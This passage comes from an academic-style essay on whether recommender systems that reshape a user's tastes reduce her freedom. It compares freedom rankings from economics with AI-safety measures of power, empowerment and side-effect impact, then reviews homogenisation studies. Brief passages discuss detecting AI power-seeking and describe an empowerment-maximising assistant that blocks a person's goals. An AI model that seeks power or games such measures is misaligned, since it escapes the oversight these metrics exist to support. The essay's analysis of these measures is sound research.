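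It also stops working if the recommender changes what the class would be worth to her, and not just her chance of finding out. Environmental economists have studied a similar problem. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) treats uncertainty about future preferences as a reason for conservation, which can be strong enough to act like a lower discount rate on future benefits. But preferences may also depend on what people conserve. Ayong Le Kama, in *Preservation and Endogenous Uncertain Future Preferences*, models future generations whose chance of changing their preferences depends on how much of a natural asset remains. Cunha-E-Sá and Costa-Duarte (2000), in *Endogenous Future Preferences and Conservation*, find that the best policy conserves less once uncertainty about future preferences depends on the state of the environment. Their result resembles Kreps's 0.05 in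 that there is less reason to preserve something if people's tastes will adapt to whatever is left without it.

Some evidence suggests that people value waiting to learn more. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) used the answers to estimate how much people would want in return for committing now instead of waiting a year to learn more. On average, it was over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. The answers were hypothetical, though, and the sample was small. In a study of Costa Rican forests, by contrast, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Neither study involved people whose preferences an AI system was changing.

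### Ranking menus by freedom

Someone might value having options for the sake of freedom, apart from any better outcome they lead to. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) looked for a way to rank menus of options by freedom alone. They started with three plausible assumptions. All menus with a single item offer the same freedom, since none of them offers a choice. Two different items offer more freedom than one. Adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom. They proved that the only rule satisfying all three assumptions is to rank menus by the number of items they contain.

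The rule treats a menu of three detective series as equal to a menu of one series, a novel and a language class. Most people take this as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong, and many economists responded by reintroducing preferences. Puppe and Xu (2010), in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, call an item essential to a menu if removing it would reduce the freedom the menu offers. To compare two menus, they combine them, identify the essential items in the combined menu, and count how many of those each original menu contains. The menu with more of them offers more freedom.

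The rule's implications depend on which items count as essential. If all of them do, the rule becomes Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule. If only a person's favourite does, the rule ranks menus by how good their best item is, so freedom is no different from getting what one wants. In between, an item can count as essential if it comes first under at least one of several preferences that matter. These might be the person's own preferences from different points of view, the preferences of everyone in her society, or those a reasonable person could have.

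The third version resembles Kreps's model without the probabilities. A taste makes the class equally essential whether Mara has a 2% or a one-in-three chance of acting on it, so by this version she has lost nothing from her year with the recommender.

Puppe and Xu show that their rule can also produce a cyclic ranking. Suppose that nobody wants a toy keyboard when a piano is available, and that otherwise every item is essential. Three toy keyboards then offer more freedom than two bicycles, by three to two. Two bicycles offer more than one piano, by two to one, and the piano offers more than the three toy keyboards, by one to zero. Puppe and Xu conclude that a good ranking needs more information than which items are essential, such as how different the items are.

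### Bob and the medical schools

Costella uses Puppe and Xu's rule to show how changing tastes can hide a loss. Her example is Bob, who wanted to be a doctor but came to prefer farming after the ban on medical education. His old menu was doctor and farmer, and his new one is farmer only. Suppose an option is essential if Bob likes it best, all things considered.

Under his old preferences, the only essential option in the combined menu is doctor. The old menu contains it and the new one does not, so the ban made him less free. Under his new preferences, the only essential option is farmer, which both menus contain, so they rank as equally free. Because he has got used to the ban, the government appears not to have reduced his freedom. Costella calls this the challenge from adaptive preferences, and it is the formal counterpart of Berlin's worry about the contented slave.

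The first solution is to ignore what Bob actually wants. Jones and Sugden (1982), in *Evaluating choice*, and several later economists judged menus by the preferences a reasonable person might have. A reasonable person might well want to be a doctor, so both careers are essential. The old menu therefore has two essential options and the new one has one, whatever Bob now feels about farming. But it is hard to say which preferences are reasonable. Costella lists several proposals, none of them generally accepted: an objective standard, the preferences the person might have in future, those of her social group, or those that enough people in her society share.

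Binder (2019), in *Agency, Freedom and Choice*, tries to avoid that dispute by using Bob's own values. A person has several identities or deep values, each with its own ranking of the options. One option ranks above another overall only if every identity ranks it at least as high. Where the identities disagree, the overall ranking has gaps, and any consistent way of filling them counts as a reasonable preference for that person. Suppose Bob sees himself as both a healer and a farmer's son, and the first identity ranks medicine highest while the second ranks farming highest. Both orders are then reasonable for him, so both careers are essential and the ban is a loss.

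Binder treats forming a preference as combining several rankings within one person, much as an election combines the rankings of many voters. This explains well why people feel torn, but it requires a lot of information. Costella objects that someone choosing a career may not know all their deeper values, let alone how each value ranks every career, and that it is hard for anyone else to find out.

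Her own repair keeps Bob's actual preferences and changes what makes an option count. An unchosen option counts if turning it down helps a person to express what she cares about, and for that it must meet three conditions:

- The person can compare it with her favourite, all things considered.
- She isn't indifferent between the two. Someone who would let a coin decide between an espresso and an americano expresses nothing by drinking either.
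- Her favourite does not beat it on every single thing she cares about. Turning down a fatal beating tells us nothing about Bob that choosing a good life doesn't already tell us.

Bob now prefers farming, but medicine still meets all three conditions: he can compare the two careers, he isn't indifferent between them, and some of his concerns still favor medicine. Costella supports the last claim by examining five accounts of adaptive preferences, including Elster's. On some accounts, a person who adapts changes how much weight he gives his concerns. On others, he judges badly between them or deceives himself. On all five, each concern still favors the same option as before. Medicine therefore counts under both Bob's old preferences and his new ones, so under either set the old menu has two options that count and the new menu has one.

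One objection uses the example of Chris, who prefers noodles with tofu to steak for the sake of the planet, the animals and the taste. Under the third condition, having steak on the menu adds nothing to his self-expression, although he may enjoy turning it down. Costella replies that Chris can make a statement by refusing steak only because other people eat it, and that in a society without meat-eaters he would have no use for the option.

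Costella admits a more serious limit. A woman in a conservative society may think a miniskirt worse than a long dress by every standard she has, because her society gave her those standards. By the third condition, a ban on miniskirts would take away nothing that helps her express herself, even if it takes away some of her freedom. Costella calls this higher-order adaptation and treats it as a separate problem.

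### When the taste changes first

Mara's menu, unlike Bob's, never shrank, so her new preference is not adaptive by Costella's definition. Each repair was a way to show that the old menu was better than the new one, but Mara's two menus are identical, so any ranking of menus gives a tie. The repairs might still work if they instead compare how many options on the menu contribute to her freedom before and after the year.

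If the list of reasonable preferences is fixed, the number cannot change, because a reasonable person might want to learn a language after the year just as before it. The fix ignores changes in what a person wants, so it works for Bob but misses the change in Mara. It is also less reliable if "reasonable" means whatever enough people in her society prefer. A government could not easily change that standard by closing a few universities, but a recommender that most of the population uses might.

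Binder's version can detect a change if it is deep enough to remove an identity. Suppose Mara used to see herself partly as someone who would live abroad one day, and only this identity put the class first. The class remains essential if she just acts on that identity less often. But if she has lost the identity, none of her reasonable preferences puts the class first any more, and her menu has one fewer essential option even though nobody has removed anything from it. Detecting this would require knowing her identities at the start as well as at the end, which doubles a requirement that Costella already thought too demanding.

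On Costella's account, too, the class still counts as long as one of Mara's concerns favours it, however their weights shift. It stops counting if that last concern disappears, or if she no longer minds what she does in the evening and would happily let autoplay decide. Both seem like real losses of what Costella calls self-expression. But her argument about Bob, that the old option always keeps some support, doesn't carry over to Mara. Elster's fox would eat the grapes if someone lowered the branch, which shows that part of him still wants them. Mara could already go to the class every evening but stays at home, so one would have to ask her whether she still has any wish to go.

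The difference between the repairs is clearest if the school closes the class at the end of the year. In Kreps's model with two items, Mara loses 0.05 from the closure, whereas she would have lost 0.5 at the start. In a ranking based on whatever she now likes best, she loses nothing. Under Binder's and Costella's repairs, she still loses something if an identity or concern that favours the class has survived the year. Only a fixed list of reasonable preferences guarantees that the closure counts for as much as it would have before she installed the recommender, but somebody other than Mara has to decide what belongs on the list.

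## Measures of power and what they miss

Computer scientists measure options with Markov decision processes rather than by ranking menus. They calculate how much an agent could achieve, or at least influence, from a given state. Some want to detect when an AI system is gaining power, and others when people are losing it. Their measures account for what happens several steps ahead, which is relevant to Mara because her class matters partly for the course abroad it leads to. But most of them give her the same score after the year as before it.

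The arithmetic is simplest if we leave out the course abroad. Mara's evenings then have three states, one for each activity, and whichever state she is in, she can choose any of the three the next evening.

### The best an agent could do

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The theorem in their title needs further assumptions, but the definition stands on its own. They call their measure POWER, in capitals:

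POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V* is the highest total reward the agent could expect from s if its reward function were R. The researcher chooses the distribution of reward functions to average over. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot control, and the fraction at the front turns a total over time into an average per step.

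If each of Mara's three activities is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn independently, her best policy is to do the most valuable one every evening. Her POWER is the expected value of the largest of three draws, which is 3/4. With two activities it would be 2/3, and with only one it would still be 1/2, because that activity might happen to be good. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that POWER does not distinguish control from luck. A state that gives its occupant high reward whatever she does has high POWER, although she controls nothing there.

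After the year with the recommender, Mara's POWER is still 3/4, because the distribution of rewards does not depend on what she likes, and V* is the value of the best policy for each reward function, whether or not she would follow it. Turner and colleagues note the odd result that, by this standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket is able to win the jackpot, because one of her possible policies is to pick the right ticket. For agents that cannot work out the best policy, they define a second version of POWER that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function.

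Empowerment involves no rewards at all. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, since it is good to be prepared. Empowerment measures this preparedness by how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. The calculation uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice among three equally likely outcomes has 1.58. The mutual information between an action A and the next state S is the entropy of S minus the entropy that remains once A is known. Empowerment is the largest value this can take:

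Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(S; A)

The maximum is over all probability distributions p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions. Engineers call this quantity the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes. When each action has only one possible outcome, the capacity equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Mara can reach three states, so her capacity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

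An outside obstacle would lower Mara's empowerment. If the buses became so bad that she ended up at home with a book half the times she set out for the class, it would drop to 1.17 bits. But a year of watching series does not lower it, because p(a) is the distribution that gives the highest score, regardless of Mara's habits. Salge and colleagues state that the calculation assumes a chooser who is free to act and not bound by any behaviour strategy. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig likewise describe the maximising behaviour as a device for scoring a state, not a prediction of what the person will do.

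Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that empowerment can be high even when a person can't get anything she wants. In their example, someone has four possible goals and three steps to act. One robot blocks all four goals but lets her flip seven switches that don't affect them. Another freezes the switches and lets her reach whichever goal she likes. Her empowerment is 9 bits with the first robot and about 3.7 with the second, so an assistant built to maximise empowerment would act like the first robot.

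Two further measures come from research on how to stop AI systems from causing unwanted side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable one state is from another as

Reachability = max over policies of the average of γ^N

where N is the number of steps it takes to get there. Without discounting, this is the highest probability of ever arriving that any policy can give. For Mara and the class it is 1 before the year and 1 after it.

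The other measure, attainable utility, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. They reason that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue arbitrary objectives will often keep its ability to pursue the right one, even if its designers have specified that one badly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives the formula for the impact of an action a compared with a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing:

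Impact = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Qᵢ is the highest expected total reward the agent could get under the i-th auxiliary reward function after taking that action, and the sum is over all of these functions. If Mara is the agent, her year has no impact by this measure, since she could do as well under every reward function as before.

However, this measure was designed for the AI system. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes the method as penalising an agent for changing *its own* ability to complete other tasks. Mara is part of the recommender's environment. If one of the auxiliary rewards were for getting her to the class, a year that made her either harder or easier to coax out of the house would count as an impact, because the formula uses absolute changes. So attainable utility can register a shift in Mara's tastes only as a change in what the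 recommender could get her to do, not in what she can do for herself.

### Why the scores cannot change

Oberman's general framework explains why so many measures fail in the same way. Each policy an agent might follow from a given state produces a pattern of visits, which records how much time the agent spends in each state and what it does there. The state's feasible set is the collection of all these patterns. One state gives at least as much power as another if its feasible set contains the other's or, equivalently, if its best achievable result is at least as good under every possible utility function. Many pairs of states cannot be compared this way, such as being rich but unable to leave the house and being poor but able to travel. Oberman treats POWER and empowerment as different ways of reducing the feasible set to a single number so that any pair can be compared.

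The states, the actions and the chances of moving between states determine the feasible set, which includes the patterns produced by every policy, however unlikely the person is to follow it. A pure change of taste alters none of these, so the feasible set and any number calculated from that set alone stay the same. This holds for any discount factor, time horizon or distribution of rewards the researcher picked beforehand, and however extreme the change is. If Mara's chance of going to the class fell to one in a million, her POWER and her empowerment would be the same as on the day she installed the recommender.

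One way around the proof is to count a person's tastes as part of her state, as Carroll and colleagues do in their dynamic-reward MDP. Mara would then end the year in a different state from the one she started in, but that alone would not lower her score, since an ideal chooser in her new state could still go to the class. The score would fall only if the model also made some states of mind hard to return to, or made some of her attempts fail. In the first case, the score would measure lock-in, but it would count a lasting love of opera as a loss for the same reason. In the second, it would measure a loss of ability, not a change of taste.

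### Modelling how the person behaves

Some measures replace the ideal chooser with a model of the person. Heitzig and Potham start with the chance that she would attain a given goal if she pursued it, C, which they discount if the goal takes time to reach. They then combine these chances over all the goals she might have, in what they call individual power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over the possible goals g. If she can attain any of three goals for certain, her individual power is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so the sum inside the logarithm is in effect the number of goals she can attain. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of axioms. One of them requires that a choice between two certain outcomes give more power than a choice between two coin tosses, so the exponent ζ must be greater than 1. They favour 2, partly for symmetry. With that exponent, someone with full control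 over three outcomes scores 1.58, compared with −1.58 if pure chance decides among the same three outcomes.

A habit can change a person's score on this measure. Suppose that after a year of autoplay, Mara always manages to watch a series when she wants to, but reads on only 80% of the evenings when she means to and gets to the class on only half of the evenings when she means to go. With exponent 2 and no discounting, her individual power is log₂(1 + 0.64 + 0.25), or 0.92 bits, as if she had 1.89 goals within her power instead of three. Figures like these could enter the calculation through the model Heitzig and Potham suggest, in which people act partly from habit and partly from imperfect deliberation.

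Comparing the bad buses with a habit that keeps her at home equally often shows most clearly how individual power differs from empowerment. If either one causes half of her attempts to get to the class to fail, and nothing else gets in her way, her individual power is 1.17 bits. Her empowerment is also 1.17 bits with the buses, but it is 1.58 bits with the habit, because empowerment is calculated for an ideal chooser, who wouldn't have the habit.

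But if her tastes are the only thing that has changed, her individual power stays at 1.58 bits. This follows from the neutrality axiom, which requires the score to depend only on how attainable the possible goals are.

Because the measure favors reliability, it also gives a higher score to someone who gets better at what she already does well and worse, by the same amount, at what she finds hard. If Mara's success rate at reading rose from 0.8 to 0.95 and her success rate at getting to the class fell from 0.5 to 0.35, her average success would not change, but her individual power would rise from 0.92 to 1.02 bits. Such a change is close to the narrowing that people worry recommenders cause.

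Individual power handles oversized menus better than empowerment does. If someone is nine times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other given item, her individual power is about 1.0 bits with three items on the menu, peaks at 1.34 bits with eight, and falls below zero with a hundred. Her empowerment would keep rising as the menu grew. Thousands of extra series could therefore reduce Mara's individual power if they made it harder for her to find what she wanted.

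All of these scores also depend on how finely the researcher divides up the outcomes. If Mara can attain each of three goals for certain and the school then closes the class, her individual power falls from 1.58 bits to 1. If the researcher lists a thousand series as separate goals, her power is about 9.97 bits with or without the class. Empowerment behaves similarly. Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule had this problem with the three detective series, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the result if it includes many more variations of some goals than of others.

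Even without such problems, the measures can rank different situations as best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, and ranked the states by empowerment and by a figure that rises with individual power. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings. These simulations had none of the useless switches and bad habits that make the two measures differ most, because every outcome was a possible goal and every person pursued her goals perfectly.

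### What a person can guarantee

Oberman is concerned with an AI that can only give advice, and measures a person's power by what she can secure whatever the adviser says:

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(x, ε, π, σ)

In this formula, x is the state of the world and ε is reliance, the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. π is her own plan, which cannot depend on the advice, and σ is the adviser's choice of messages. V is the resulting value under some utility function. She picks the best plan she can, assuming the adviser will then send the messages that are worst for her.

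If Mara follows the recommender on half her evenings and her own plan on the others, she can guarantee herself the activity of her choice only half the time. This is true even if the recommender always suggests what she already had in mind. Oberman defends using the worst case by citing the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, whether or not that person does so. The subject of a kindly master is in this position, and so is a user who no longer checks a good adviser's answers.

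The guarantee consists of one value for each utility function Mara might have, so a change in which function is hers does not alter it. Oberman calculates a person's loss using the utility function that person had at the start. The paper explicitly leaves drift in what people want outside its model, as future work. Its supplement relates this gap to three well-known accounts of power in political science. Robert Dahl's is about getting people to do what they would not otherwise do, and Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's is about keeping options from being considered. Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, which typically leaves them with no grievance to report. The model covers the first two kinds of power but not the third, which is where Mara's case belongs if only her tastes have changed.

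The table gives her scores under each measure. The last column uses the success rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and the assumption that she follows the recommender on half her evenings.

| Measure | At the start | After the year, if only her tastes changed | After the year, if habit and reliance also get in her way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of her menu | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reachability of the class, undiscounted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
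| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| One-step empowerment | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Individual power, with exponent 2 and no discounting | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Share of evenings she can guarantee | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of her choices | 1.58 bits | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |

The first four measures depend on what an ideal chooser could do in Mara's place, so no change in Mara affects them. Individual power and the guarantee depend partly on how she behaves, and they fall if she becomes less able to carry out her plans. Only the entropy of her choices falls when just her tastes change.

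### Weighting goals by what she wants now

An obvious way to account for people's tastes is to give more weight to the goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham mention this as a possible extension. The AI would start out ignorant of people's goals, learn about them from experience, and replace the plain sum in the formula with an average weighted by its current beliefs.

For Mara, this would hide most of the damage. If she starts out able to attain all three goals, the average before taking the logarithm is 1. Once the habit has set in, the average falls to 0.63 if the three goals have equal weight. But an AI that inferred her goals from her recent choices would give the series a weight of 0.90, reading 0.08 and the class 0.02, and the average would then be 0.96. Her trouble getting to the class would barely lower the average because she now rarely wants to go.

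The weighted score can even go up. Suppose Mara had always been shy, with success rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 from the beginning. Over the year, her score would rise from 0.63 to 0.96, although she had become no better at anything. As in the problem of the contented slave, she would have gained power, on this measure, by giving up on what she found difficult.

POWER has the same weakness if the researcher picks the distribution of rewards to suit the agent. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution that rewards only being in a dead-end state gives that state the maximum POWER, even though an agent there can never leave. Using a fixed and varied set of goals avoids this result, but it also prevents the measure from detecting changes in preferences.

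### Entropy and indecision

The entropy of Mara's choices falls from 1.58 bits to 0.54, so it might look like the measure to use. It comes from the formula

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each activity. It needs no list of goals and no model of an ideal chooser, and anyone with a record of her evenings could estimate it.

Entropy can give its highest score to someone who cannot decide what they want. Mara's original probabilities of one third each could describe a person who is in the mood for a series on some evenings, a book on others and company on the rest, and who does what she is in the mood for. They could also describe a person who rolls a die because she has no idea what she wants. Both have an entropy of 1.58 bits, while someone who loved the class and went every night would score zero. A recommender could restore the later Mara's score to 1.58 bits by sending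 her to a random activity every evening, but this would not give her any more control over her life.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a measure, goal revelation, that can distinguish the two people. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and what then happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. The rest of the variation in the person's behaviour comes from chance, exploration or error. All 1.58 bits are revelation for the woman who follows her moods, and none are for the one with the die. People who pursue a goal well tend to act with little randomness, so an assistant that rewarded randomness would hinder them.

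Revelation is not enough either, because it stays the same if a person reliably gets the wrong thing. In one of their examples, someone has two possible goals and attains whichever she pursues 90% of the time. If the interface is rewired so that pursuing either goal produces the other's outcome, revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer can still work out what she was after, but her chance of getting what she wants drops from 90% to zero. A useful measure therefore has to depend on whether what a person does fits what they want, and if their wants have changed, whoever applies the measure has to choose which wants to use.

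### The tastes she would otherwise have had

One possible repair is to judge Mara's new choices by the tastes she would have had without the recommender. Imagine a second Mara who never installed it but is otherwise the same, and compare what the two of them do each evening. The match rate is the share of evenings on which they choose the same activity:

Match rate = Σ P(A = a and A* = a)

Here A is what Mara does, A* is what the second Mara does, and the sum runs over the three activities. Suppose the second Mara follows her moods, which favour each activity a third of the time. At the start the two are the same person, so the match rate is 1. If Mara's choices after the year are independent of those moods, the match rate is (0.90 + 0.08 + 0.02)/3, or 1/3.

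The match rate is 1/3 because what Mara does no longer depends on her mood. It would also be 1/3 if she rolled a die every evening, so random recommendations could restore her entropy but not her match rate. If the worth of each activity on a given evening is again a random draw between 0 and 1, following her moods gives her 3/4 on average, and ignoring them gives her 1/2. Turner and colleagues get the same drop in their second version of POWER when they replace an agent that chooses well with one that acts at random. Their version uses the policy an agent would follow *if it had* a given reward function, whereas the repair uses what Mara actually does on evenings when she would have wanted something else. The repair can therefore detect a change in her tastes as well as a failure to act on them.

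The drawback is that nobody can observe the second Mara. A randomised experiment could give the recommender to half of a large group. It would show how often each half chose each activity, but not what any individual user would have done on the same evening without the recommender. Suppose the control group chose each activity a third of the time, while users of the recommender watched a series 90% of the time and chose the other two activities 8% and 2% of the time. The average match rate could then be anywhere from 23% to 43%. It would be 43% if users read or went to the class only when they would have done so anyway, and 23% if they did so only on evenings when they would otherwise have watched a series. Narrowing the range would take a model of how individual tastes develop, and the result would be only as reliable as that model.

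Someone also has to decide what the second Mara does with her time. If she spends the year watching ordinary television and then chooses series, reading and the class with probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the match rate is 69%, even if the two women's choices are unrelated from one evening to the next. Oberman's model has a similar problem. It always compares the person with how she would have acted without the adviser, although her unaided skills may fade with disuse, and Oberman accepts that the baseline is still a modelling choice.

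The repair also assumes that Mara originally had tastes to match. If the original Mara chose at random, two copies of her would have agreed on only a third of evenings even before the recommender, and a year with it would not change the match rate.

Finally, the match rate measures how far a person has moved from where she would have been, regardless of whether the move was good for her. The woman whose friend took her to the opera for a year would also score badly, since without him she would still be listening to pop. Unlike Mara, she knew roughly what was happening to her tastes, but the formula doesn't account for this difference.

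## Homogenised tastes

When a recommender makes Mara's evenings resemble everybody else's, researchers call it homogenisation. They use the word for four changes that can happen separately:

- One person consumes less variety.
- People differ less from one another in what they consume.
- A few products take a larger share of everything consumed.
- People's tastes change, so that they come to want the same things.

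Only a change in people's tastes is a preference shift. Variety, difference and concentration describe what people do, and they don't have to move together. Suppose ten people spend equal time listening to music, each to a different obscure band, until a recommender gets all of them to spend half that time on the same hit. Each person now hears two acts instead of one, so individual variety has gone up. But any two people now share half their listening, where they used to share none, and the hit takes half of all plays, where each band used to take a tenth. These figures don't show whether anyone's tastes have changed. If all ten would go straight back to their old bands without the recommender, their tastes probably haven't changed.

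Being like other people doesn't in itself narrow anyone's future options. When Mara chose each activity a third of the time, everyone else in town could have done the same without changing her chance of going abroad. Her practically reachable futures shrink directly only if her own life becomes less varied. Other people's choices affect her mainly by changing the options available to her.

### Exposure, choice and retraining

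Most worries about homogenisation start from a feedback loop. A recommender shows some items prominently, and people choose mostly from what they see. The operator then retrains the recommender on those choices. The new version ranks the chosen items higher, so people see less of everything else, and the cycle repeats. The flaw is in the retraining, because recorded choices reflect both what people like and what they happened to see. If the recommender never shows Mara the language class, her history contains no visits to it, and the next version is even less likely to show it.

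Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) ran an early simulation of this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. The simulation had 100 users, and new items arrived at every step. Each user picked one item at a time, based on how appealing it looked and how high it ranked in the recommendations. An item in tenth place had to look more than six times as appealing as the top item to be chosen over it.

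Chaney and colleagues then compared the items that pairs of similar users had consumed. When they trained the recommenders only once, users became slightly more alike and then drifted apart again. When they retrained at every step, users kept growing more alike, beyond the level that ideal recommendations would have produced, without getting more enjoyment from their choices. This happened with every type of recommender except one that made random suggestions. Users who got less enjoyment also tended to resemble their nearest neighbours more. Two of the methods made users about equally alike, but one concentrated consumption on fewer items, so similarity between users and concentration of consumption can vary separately.

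Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed in this simulation. People's consumption histories can therefore converge while their preferences stay as different as before.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let tastes move. In their simulation a user has a level of interest μ in each item, and clicks on it with probability

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

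For some items, each click raises the user's interest by a small fixed amount, and each time she ignores the item, her interest falls by the same amount. For other items, clicking lowers her interest and ignoring raises it, as with a song she tires of when she hears it repeatedly. If her interest in an item of the first kind starts at zero and moves by 0.01 at a time, she begins with a 50% chance of clicking. The chance is 73% once she has clicked the item 100 more times than she has ignored it, and 95% once the difference reaches 300.

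The simulated recommenders showed five items at a time. Under all of them except the random one, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five most self-reinforcing items. Jiang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that reappears indefinitely will at some point drift arbitrarily far from where it began. Even random recommendations only slow this drift. Greater accuracy can make it worse, because a recommender that predicts a user's interests perfectly and always shows her what she likes gives those interests the most chances to grow. Jiang and colleagues propose adding new items at a steady rate and limiting how often any one of them appears.

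The theorem holds for people whose interest reinforces itself in this way, but it is an assumption that real people are like that. The simulation shows what a recommender would do to such users. It doesn't provide evidence that clicking on series makes Mara like them more.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) have since observed the retraining step in a field experiment on a short-video service, reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. The service ran a campaign promoting clips of celebrities urging viewers to go to bed, and boosted the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group. During the campaign week, that group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

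Luo and colleagues explain that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to collect any data on whether they liked it. The campaign produced that data, and later versions of the feed included more celebrity content. They interpret this as revealing a taste that users already had, but a taste created by the clips would have produced similar clicks, so it is hard to tell from usage records which happened. In either case, the experiment supports the claim that lack of exposure can leave a recommender without data on what someone would enjoy. It also suggests that showing Mara the language class for a week might be enough to change her feed beyond that week.

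### What better recommendations did at Netflix

The largest experiment on the question found that improving a recommender made viewing less concentrated on a few hits, the opposite of what the simulations might suggest. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), by Aridor, Chou and colleagues, covers 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got every improvement Netflix made during the period.

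The researchers defined superstars as the most-played 5% of titles and the long tail as the least-played half. With the updated recommender, recommendations and viewing shifted from the superstars towards the titles in between, while the long tail's share hardly changed. The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares. In the example of the ten listeners, the index would rise from 0.10 to 0.275 when the hit arrives. At Netflix, it fell by 5.7% for recommendations and by 1.2% for plays.

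Aridor and colleagues attribute this to differences in how much data each title generates. Many people watch a blockbuster, so a recommender soon has plenty of evidence about who likes it. Blockbusters are also a safe guess for viewers whose tastes are unclear. A better recommender needs less data to predict who would like a moderately popular title, so it resorts to blockbusters less often. The rarest titles still generate too little data to benefit.

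Viewers in the updated group also played 1.2% more distinct titles, which suggests slightly more variety within each person's viewing, although their total viewing time rose by 0.37%, or about 27 seconds a day for someone who watches for two hours. The experiment compared concentration only within Netflix, so it doesn't show what those viewers would otherwise have been doing.

It also compared one good recommender with a slightly better one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) examined larger changes, using a statistical model of the choices of two million American subscribers. It estimates that going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4%, and that recommending whatever is most popular would reduce it by 12%. Both would make viewing less diverse. Random recommendations would reduce engagement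 by 16% and add hardly any diversity. Netflix employed or paid every researcher on both studies, which is also why they had access to the data.

These results make it hard to argue that recommenders in general concentrate consumption. A crude recommender may do so while a good one spreads consumption out. The results don't show whether people's tastes changed, because the experiment counted plays while the two groups saw different homepages. If Netflix had then shown both groups the same homepage, any remaining difference in what they chose would have been evidence about their tastes.

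### Retail: more variety for each shopper, less for all

In online shopping, variety within a person's purchases and variety across the market can move in opposite directions, as they did for the ten listeners. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people to simulate what they would buy next from regularly retrained recommenders. Each simulated shopper's purchases became more varied, while overall demand concentrated on fewer products.

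*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, complicates the first half of that finding. It simulated two years of purchases on Amazon and listening on the music service Last.fm with eight recommenders, and varied how often people followed the recommendations, from never to always. It measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal shares and approaches 1 when one item gets nearly everything.

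The 2025 paper found that, at the end of the two years, people who had followed recommendations more often generally had more even consumption than people who had followed them less, especially on Last.fm. But each group's consumption became steadily less even over time. Heavier use of recommendations gave people a more varied start but did not stop the decline.

The market-wide results depended on the algorithm and the type of product. With one recommender on Amazon, the Gini coefficient for all purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everybody always did. In the researchers' example, raising the share of choices that followed recommendations from 20% to 80% increased sales of coffee, the most popular item, by 36% and reduced sales of electrical outlets by 86%. Three of the recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different shoppers' purchases.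 On Last.fm the overlap rose by at most about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in each person's variety to the feedback loop, but the decline also appeared when nobody followed any recommendations, so something else must cause at least part of it. One possible cause is the rule for how simulated people choose on their own, since 40% of the items they consider are ones they have already bought most often. This rule would tend to make them repeat purchases with or without a recommender. The simulation starts from real purchases, but everything after that depends on rules like this one.

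### Agents that choose for people

A recommender gives a person a list to pick from, while an AI agent can pick for her. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (2025), Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues tested how letting an agent choose affects both how much a person's choices differ from other people's and how varied her own choices are.

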